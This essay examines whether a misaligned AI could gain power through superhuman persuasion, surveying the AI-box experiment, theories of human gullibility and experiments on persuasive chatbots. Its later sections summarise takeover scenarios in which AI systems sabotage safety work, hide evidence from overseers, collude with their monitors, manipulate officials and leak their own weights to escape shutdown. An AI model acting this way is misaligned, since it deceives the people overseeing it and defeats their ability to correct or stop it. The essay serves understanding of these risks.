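# Could a misaligned AI gain power through superhuman persuasion?

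## The claim and the case against it, 2002–2022

Superhuman persuasion is the hypothetical ability of an AI system to change what people believe, want or do clearly better than the best human persuaders can. It matters in AI safety because a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would at first run on machines that people own and can switch off. If it could persuade its operators, a government or the public to grant it access, money or authority, it would not need to overpower them. Researchers have argued since at least 2002 about whether that could happen.

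People have argued about several different claims. The strongest is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk anyone into anything. A much weaker claim is that AI can change more minds in conversation than a skilled human would. Some researchers worry less about argument than about trust. If presidents and chief executives come to rely on AI advisers, those advisers could steer them without having to win a debate. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. Most of the early dispute was about the strongest claim.

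### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means influencing people through communication, without force or payment. Much of it is welcome, as when someone hires a coach to talk them into exercising. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. It defines AI output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output has the same kind of effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions. Deception is one form of manipulation, but playing on someone's emotions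 can also be manipulative, even if it leaves them with no false belief.

The philosopher Daniel Susser, one of the paper's co-authors, had proposed a stricter account with other colleagues in 2019 that defined manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Michael Klenk has since offered counterexamples to the requirement that the influence be hidden. That requirement does seem too strict, since people often notice a guilt trip and give in anyway. The DeepMind definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, which makes it easier to apply to machines because we can judge what a chatbot writes without settling whether it intends anything.

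El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. A fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. They also point out that rational persuasion can do harm when the listener lacks important information. A misaligned AI could in principle gain a good deal without lying, by giving sound reasons to someone who doesn't know a crucial fact.

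### The AI-box experiment

One early proposal for containing a dangerous AI was to keep it on sealed hardware, able to communicate only by text with its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the programmers were the weak point. He argued that a mind that thought faster and better than a human could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". People told him they could simply refuse to let the AI out, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI so that they could test this.

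In the game, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone can decide whether to release it. They talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a forfeit, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand never to give in, and may resist by using logic, being illogical or dropping out of character, but must keep talking until the minimum time is up.

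The AI player may lie, and also decides the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary machine. If the gatekeeper inspects the source code, for example, the AI player says what it looks like. The AI player may not use real bribes or real threats, and cannot win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, because the gatekeeper must decide to let the AI out. Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy so that nobody could read a transcript and conclude that they would have kept the AI in, but it also prevents outsiders from examining what changed the gatekeepers' minds.

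Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002, against Nathan Russell, and the second that July, against David McFadzean. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He wrote the fuller rules afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed the ones for the AI player. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won one, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked how losing affected him. He denies bribing anyone or using any special trick.

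An ordinary human won three of the five games, a striking record against opponents who could have typed "no" for two hours. This weakens the confident claim that words could never sway a person who has made up their mind, but it supports very little else. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". By his account, the later opponents were more curious than convinced that they could resist, and they stood to lose real money by giving in. With so few games and no transcripts, it is unclear whether the money, the opponents or luck explains the two losses.

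The rules also remove most of what protects people from a persuasive stranger. A gatekeeper cannot walk away, consult real friends, or insist that the AI convince a committee. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told that a week has passed. In the discussion under *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, a report by an AI player who lost, one commenter said they would sleep on a real AI's arguments and run them past other clever people. Yudkowsky suggested versions with several gatekeepers but said he had no time to play them. Some of the rules work against the AI, since a real system might have months instead of hours, real favours to offer, and careless staff to talk to.

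### From one gatekeeper to a takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation, which includes persuasion, as one of six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, social manipulation is supposed to let the AI escape human control, win support and nudge people towards the actions it wants. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so being more persuasive than the best human persuader would not be enough.

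An AI need not start out skilled at persuasion, because if it were good enough at AI research, it could build the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers improve a "seed" AI until it mainly improves itself, and it then prepares covertly before acting openly. Persuasion would matter most during the covert stage, when the AI pretends to be friendly and may still need people to let it out of confinement. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the underlying premise that a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. He pointed out that our ancestors' brains grew enormously before humans appeared, without a matching gain in power.

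By the time Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treated talking as one of many tools an AI could use. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, they expect that a new superintelligence would probably depend on people's cooperation at first and might have to manipulate them to get it. Their fictional AI, Sable, starts cults whose members happily serve it, pays organised criminals, and funds a laboratory through a man it has manipulated with gambling wins. Much of this is payment rather than persuasion in the strict sense. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told The Spectator that people would have time to stop a malevolent AI. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven and said it left open, among other questions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

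In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, described a danger that does not require an AI agent, meaning a system with goals of its own. He considered software that people use on each other, such as programs that analyse which messages work, feeds that choose what someone reads, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. He expected these tools to improve before AI reached human-level generality, partly because language models were advancing quickly and partly because software can learn from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists relied on slow and noisy signals. He thought even a coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

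In this account, human movements do the damage. A movement could use the tools on its own members, to harden them against rivals, and on outsiders, to recruit them. Kokotajlo thought this would probably lead to fewer and stronger ideologies and make it harder for people to notice and solve shared problems, including controlling AI. Humanity could then lose its chance to prevent a takeover well before any takeover happened. But he expected slow progress, improving defences and "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning some decline in society's ability to work out what is true. He put the chance that this mattered more than AI alignment at 5 per cent.

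### Why people may be hard to fool

Kokotajlo's list of further reading included *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), by the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which is the fullest statement of the opposing view. Mercier explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, starting from an argument about animal signals by Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listening mostly harmed the listener, evolution would produce creatures that stopped listening, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight.

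Even enemies can communicate if they have an honest signal. Some gazelles leap on the spot when wild dogs approach, and the dogs take notice because a sick or injured gazelle could not do it. Without an honest signal, communication breaks down, even between a mother and her foetus. So people will listen to a speaker whose interests conflict with theirs only if the speaker offers something that is hard to fake.

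Mercier thinks humans started out distrustful and became more open to what others told them, rather than starting out gullible and learning to doubt. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something, since they have little reason to trust one another. Humans came to accept far more information than other apes because they could check it. In these checks, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance, people compare a message with what they already believe and ask whether the speaker deserves trust. When they cannot tell where a claim came from and cannot question whoever made it, as with most of what reaches them through mass media, it is sensible to ignore whatever contradicts their own view. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that people are, if anything, too hard to influence under these conditions.

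Mercier has several explanations for why people believe the earth is flat or refuse vaccines, and few of them involve a clever liar. Many odd beliefs are "reflective", meaning that people hold them sincerely but don't act on them. Someone who had watched their employer shred incriminating documents would be frightened and keep quiet, whereas people who accuse the CIA of mass murder do so in public and show little fear of the agency. Some people profess strange things because they enjoy the company of others who profess them. Opposition to vaccines has appeared wherever there are vaccines, but the stated reasons vary from place to place. Opponents of smallpox inoculation, for example, once warned that it would turn people into cows. Mercier infers that the unease comes first and people pick up the justification afterwards. He adds that nearly everyone who holds such beliefs has also heard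 the correct account and rejected it, so their error is to distrust too much.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that human appetites evolved to choose a healthy diet, but food scientists then invented nacho-flavoured crisps, and professional persuaders may have learned to exploit human judgement in the same way. Mercier replied that even with unlimited cheap calories, most overweight people exceed their needs by only about 10 per cent, so the mismatch is real but smaller than one might fear. This is a fair answer about advertisers, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned AI, because the evolutionary argument concerns averages, and a listener who has often benefited from a speaker's advice can still be ruined by following it once more.

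Mercier's theory also holds that people are open to good arguments, which those who cite it against AI persuasion tend to forget. In laboratory studies, people who are confident of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle change their minds quite readily once someone shows them a good argument. Mercier thinks argument produces the largest changes of mind, and says that among friends, family and colleagues people mostly change their views when they should.

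### What campaigns achieve

Political scientists had meanwhile been measuring how much professional persuaders sway voters, and usually found that they hardly do, a result known as "minimal effects". Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect on candidate choice of zero. They then added nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero.

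They found exceptions. Contact long before election day had an effect if researchers measured it straight away, but the effect decayed. Campaigns could also move voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in identifying persuadable voters. The gains in the second case were sizeable. *What Campaigns Need to Know*, a brief for practitioners by Kalla and Broockman (2017), reports that the canvassing group Working America used early experiments to choose its targets and, in one state, won 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than with targeting based on polls and intuition.

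Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested the common objection that small average effects conceal large effects on the right people at the right moment. In each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016, they randomly assigned a new representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans to watch either real presidential campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates and said how they meant to vote. The study included 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants.

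The advertisements moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. They moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Attack advertisements had about the same effect as positive ones, and effects were similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground and other states. The study's *Errata* correct eight errors, none of which changes a conclusion.

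Even small effects can be useful, though. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They found "small but meaningful variation" between advertisements, so a campaign gains something by testing many and keeping the best. Small effects can also be cost-effective. A Cato Institute brief on research by Hunt Allcott and colleagues concludes that Facebook and Instagram advertising had at most a minimal effect on the 2020 election, yet puts the return at up to 30 net votes per $1,000, against an earlier estimate of 6 for television. Kokotajlo expected software to supply messages that were both cheap and constantly tested.

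Nearly all of this evidence concerns American voters choosing a president, who are unusually hard to persuade because they already have a party, know the candidates and hear from both sides for months. An engineer deciding whether to give an AI system more access, or a minister asking it about an unfamiliar policy, may have no prior view and hear no opposing arguments.

### What each side would have expected of persuasive machines

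Yudkowsky's claim was about minds well beyond the human level, so early chatbots' failure to persuade people would not have counted against it. Nor would it have counted against Bostrom's, since he thought the superpower would be decisive only once it exceeded everyone else's abilities combined, and that the AI would hide its intentions until then. The boldest version of the claim is therefore very hard to test in advance. Kokotajlo's version is easier to test. He would have expected chatbots and coaches to become steadily more persuasive as language models improved, with modest gains per conversation and movements eager to use them.

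Based on the campaign experiments, one would have predicted that a machine urging people to vote for a presidential candidate would shift them by about a point or less, that clever targeting would add little, and that most of the change would fade before election day. On Mercier's theory, the effect would depend on the setting. Machine-written propaganda sent out in bulk by unknown sources should fail, since people already ignore most of what strangers tell them. A chatbot that knows the facts and patiently answers objections could do better, because it offers the exchange of arguments that mass media lack. His theory can easily explain large changes of mind caused by accurate, relevant arguments, but not ones caused by bad arguments from a speaker people have good reason to distrust.

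## The first experiments on persuasive chatbots, 2023 to autumn 2025

Predictions about persuasive AI multiplied in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that language is the operating system of human culture, because laws, money, nations and friendships all depend on it. They argued that an AI that mastered language could manipulate a civilisation without physical force. A month later, Harari argued in The Economist that intimacy would be AI's most effective weapon, since people who grew attached to a chatbot might change their opinions for it as they would for a friend.

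Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more specific forecast on 25 October 2023. He wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He did not say whom an AI would have to out-persuade, or about what, so it is hard to tell when the forecast would count as fulfilled. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) said that events had proved him right, but it was about chatbots that make users feel understood, which is closer to Harari's worry than to winning arguments. By the time of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman had become more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

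Also in October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They accepted that AI would make false content cheaper, more polished and easier to tailor. But they argued that extra supply should add little, because the people who consume most misinformation already have more than they can read. They added that propagandists could already make convincing fakes without AI, and that tailoring messages to individuals had shown weak results.

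### Machine-written propaganda and opinion pieces

Researchers had already begun testing whether AI could write persuasive text. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write new articles making the same points, and surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propagandist's main claim, compared with 43.5 per cent of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda. When a person improved the instructions and picked the best of three outputs on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent.

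These increases are far larger than those in the campaign experiments, but the task was easier. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Few Americans would have had a settled view on that, and participants answered straight after reading an article that asserted it, with nobody to contradict it. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found small effects on familiar policies, and the AI messages were about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people.

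In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared successive versions of its Claude models. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Three people wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Each model wrote arguments under four different instructions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated it again. The study involved 3,832 people.

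Each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. Human arguments still scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the newest model, was not statistically significant. Most readers shifted their views by one point or not at all. The human writers were not experts, so "human level" here meant that of a motivated amateur. Of the four instructions given to the models, the most persuasive was the one that allowed them to invent facts and sources.

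Anthropic also tried replacing the human readers with AI judges, but the judges' scores correlated poorly with people's, so an AI in 2024 would have had to practise its arguments on real people. This matters for the more alarming forecasts, because an AI that could accurately simulate its audience could rehearse thousands of arguments in private.

### Why larger models gained so little

Anthropic's result suggested that persuasiveness would keep rising as models improved. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, which examined whether larger models persuade better. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. The researchers used 24 models, ranging from 70 million parameters to an estimated 300 billion or more. They gave the open models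 the same additional training so that differences in training would not obscure the effect of size. In April and May 2024, 25,982 Americans stated their views on one of ten political issues, most of them after reading a single message of 150 to 250 words written by a model or a human researcher.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points compared with a control group that read nothing. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. Going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters would therefore add only as much as going from 7 billion to 70 billion, although it takes ten times as many extra parameters. A curve that fitted the data slightly better flattened even sooner, and implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than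 a point.

Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models in the study, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the only feature of the messages that predicted persuasiveness was whether the text was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This plausibly explains the results, because the smallest models often failed that test, while the largest already had perfect scores and could not improve on them.

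The finding is good evidence against the idea that size alone will make a model's written messages irresistible. But it covers only the effect of making models larger, and developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. The finding is also limited to short messages to strangers, where a more capable model has little chance to use its extra ability because it cannot find out why the reader disagrees or answer the reader's objections. Mercier's theory implied that the large changes of mind would occur in back-and-forth exchanges.

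### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether conversation with a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often explained these beliefs as meeting emotional needs, which would make them resistant to facts. The researchers suspected instead that believers had never seen good enough counterevidence to their own reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which either argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated.

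Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent of its starting level, and the effect was still there two months later. People with deeply entrenched beliefs also became less convinced, and belief in conspiracies the chatbot had never mentioned fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the chatbot's claims true and none false.

The published data contained errors, and in 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told Science that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size, and the journal began evaluating them. The central finding still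 looks sound. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cut the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the reduction at about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

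It is also hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that people do not change their minds, though it fits Mercier's view that they respond to good arguments. *Just the facts*, a follow-up experiment with 1,297 people, varied key features of the conversations in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them. But the facts supported the chatbot's case in these experiments, and they might not support the case a misaligned AI would make to gain power.

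### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence.

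| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Change after arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
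| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, then, the chatbot was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the first two experiments, participants even rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. Large shifts in belief, however, were more common in the first experiment when the AI argued against the theory. In that case 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for the theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was also an exception among the newer models. It usually argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it, and so reduced belief by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

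Instructing the model to be truthful cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, partly because in some conversations the model stopped defending the theory once it started presenting accurate facts. Some of the effect remained because a chatbot can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Checking each statement would not catch this technique, which is known as paltering.

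These results count against the more comforting reading of Mercier's theory, on which people can generally tell good arguments from bad. They do not refute the theory itself, because the participants had no strong view to defend, no particular reason to think the chatbot was lying, and no easy way to check a dozen factual claims in the middle of a conversation. The new beliefs could also be reversed. When the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started, though outside a laboratory somebody would first have to notice the deception.

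The change in belief only partly carried over to what people were willing to share in public. Conversations against a conspiracy made participants much less willing to post in its favour, but conversations promoting it had little effect on posting. This fits Mercier's point that people can hold a belief without acting on it. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot argued for or against the conspiracy, while frequent AI users changed theirs less.

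### Debates and personal data

None of these experiments showed whether a human could have done as well in the same conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They matched 900 people with either another participant or GPT-4 for a ten-minute online debate, and told each person which side to argue. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

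With the personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent compared with a human who lacked the data, which does not mean it changed 81 per cent more minds. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4 per cent of the time. A simpler calculation in the paper gives an advantage of 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. Without the data, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform humans, and having the data did not detectably make humans more persuasive.

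In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew the original paper's claim that personalisation had given GPT-4 a proven advantage. They had miscalculated the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, and the corrected difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). Their finding that GPT-4 with the data had an advantage over humans still stands.

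The debate format probably affected the results too. Arguing for an assigned side tends to make people believe it, and in every other condition participants ended up further from their opponent's view than they started. Part of GPT-4's effect was to counteract this tendency, which might not arise in an ordinary conversation. Its advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

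Other experiments also found little benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 used people's details to write messages for them, but these were no more persuasive than generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones, and found no clear benefit from conversation. In mid-2025 it was therefore still uncertain whether, on polarised political issues, talking to an AI was more persuasive than reading what it wrote.

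The evidence that AI could out-argue people was stronger where questions had right answers. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who had money at stake. Each tried to steer people taking a quiz towards right or wrong answers, and the AI did better at both. AI persuasion was already superhuman by the modest standard of beating paid members of the public in a short conversation, though people care much less about a quiz answer than about their politics or control over a computer system.

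### The Reddit experiment

All these participants knew they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were being studied. They used AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

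In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. When they told the forum's moderators about the experiment, the moderators complained that it had broken the forum's rules and manipulated people who never agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

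Without a full paper, outsiders cannot examine the analysis. The researchers compared the AI with ordinary commenters rather than with people randomly assigned to the same posts, so the AI may have replied to easier cases. Some of its success may also have come from the life stories it invented. A delta is also a public courtesy from people who have asked to hear the other side, and it does not show what they believed a week later. The episode is better evidence that AI accounts could pass as people for months than of how persuasive those accounts were.

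### The elections of 2024

Countries with more than 40 per cent of the world's population were due to hold elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt the results. Polls cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that majorities in all 29 countries surveyed were worried about AI manipulating public opinion. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. That same month, an automated phone call using a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary.

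The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. In most of the deceptive cases, someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI by hiring a video editor or an actor. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier had predicted, that the demand for misinformation was a bigger problem than the supply. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the same institute in 2025, Simon and Altay similarly concluded that the predicted disruption had not arrived and that mass persuasion remained difficult for the same reasons as always.

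Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the laboratory results mattered for takeover scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They pointed out that in most experiments, participants lose nothing by changing their minds. Someone who tells a researcher that they now doubt a conspiracy theory gives up very little, but an engineer who helps an AI evade its controls risks their career and possibly much more. None of the experiments from this period tested whether AI could persuade people to take risks anywhere near that large.

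The calm elections of 2024 are weaker evidence than the costs argument, because they reflect only one year's systems and how people used them. Most of the election cases involved fake images, audio and video, and very few voters had a long political conversation with a chatbot built to persuade them. A shift of half a point would also have been almost impossible to detect in the results. Better models could make such conversations more effective, and experiments published from December 2025 onwards tested these conversations directly on voters. But a better model does not by itself get undecided voters to talk to it.

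## How persuasion could become power: scenarios and safeguards since 2025

In the best-known takeover scenarios since 2025, the AI has easy access to people in power because they already consult it every day. They ask it for help, find it useful and gradually let it do more. The gatekeeper in the earlier AI-box experiment, by contrast, knew that the AI was trying to get out and only had to keep refusing.

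### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about superhuman AI with two endings. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and offer the story as their best guess at one possible future. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research and leads a Chinese rival by about two months. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. The company had tried to train it to be honest, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training could not separate honest answers from ones that only looked honest.

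OpenBrain's staff notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, which suggests that it has been secretly sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity also flag thoughts about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, but a whistleblower leaks a memo, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, while others warn that a pause could let China take the lead. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

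Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 first uses the company's emails and internal messages to work out which findings would make the committee stop, and makes sure they never appear. It also produces polished evidence that it deserves more trust. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would be fairly easy, because the committee has already decided that the danger is small and has seen nothing since to change its mind.

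Next, Agent-5 shows what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants more efficiently, inventing profitable products and helping the military against China. The committee grants it more autonomy but keeps the monitoring system, which consists of older models. Most are too weak for the job, and the strongest, Agent-4, is colluding with Agent-5, which also designed much of the system. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders urge the president to press on, and he agrees.

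Senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders then get direct access to Agent-5. Most of them talk to it for hours every day, and losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Agent-5 begins to slant its advice, playing down arguments for anything that would harm its interests. It also brokers favours between the people it advises, for example by telling one of them that a certain senator wants something and might support their plans in return. It mostly obeys the rules, because people could still switch it off if it attempted a coup.

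In the scenario, the authorities accept almost all of the American AI's recommendations by mid-2028. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing, and both countries rush to arm. The two AIs later arrange a peace deal that serves only themselves. Their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030, when it runs a vast robot economy and no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

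### How much of this is persuasion?

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything". They think this might be possible but did not want their story to depend on it. In the story, Agent-5 does ordinary office politics and lobbying, and they say the plot would still make sense if the AI were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist.

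This seems right about charm and rhetoric, but Agent-5 has advantages no lobbyist has. It knows what nearly everyone in the company and the government is doing, gives better advice than any human, and helped build the system meant to monitor it. The story also depends on several things going wrong at once. Agent-5's misalignment has to remain unproven, the race with China has to make any delay feel dangerous, officials have to rely on the AI too heavily to question it, and the monitoring has to fail unnoticed.

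In this story, persuasive skill mostly speeds up a transfer of power that began for other reasons. Without the race, the committee could have shelved Agent-4 for a few months while researchers investigated, and sound monitoring would have forced Agent-5 to explain away a record of its own sabotage. The 6–4 vote matters most, and it happens before Agent-5 exists. Humans supply the arguments on both sides, and two switched votes would have reversed the result. Persuasion matters more later, when the AI reassures doubters and alarms generals, but by then its position is already strong.

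Experiments with chatbots and strangers are therefore weak evidence about whether the scenario is plausible. Evidence of how readily officials defer to AI would be more useful, and there are some early signs. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans to put leading AI models on every network in his department, including classified ones. In Britain, police justified a ban on Israeli football fans partly by citing an earlier visit by the team that an AI had made up, and nobody checked in time. But there was more accountability than Agent-5 ever faces in the scenario, since the error came out and the local police chief lost his job over the affair.

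Persuasion plays a larger part in a sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). When the US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, Agent-4 leaks its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. It then contacts leaders in several dozen countries, conceding that they have reason not to trust it completely but saying they should trust the United States even less. The appeal is plausible because these leaders already fear American dominance, so Agent-4 only has to give them a reason to do something they find attractive. Mercier's theory allows for this kind of persuasion.

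### Would an AI adviser be worse than a human one?

Leaders have always relied on biased advisers. Technical experts often exaggerate threats from their own field, some have political leanings, and politicians trust them too much or too little. This has led to bad decisions but has not brought down democracies, and sceptics expect biased AI advisers to cause problems of a similar size. They would worry more if events moved too fast for leaders to follow, even with help from rival advisers, and if doing nothing would be disastrous. They also doubt that developers would leave a model's statements unconstrained on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned.

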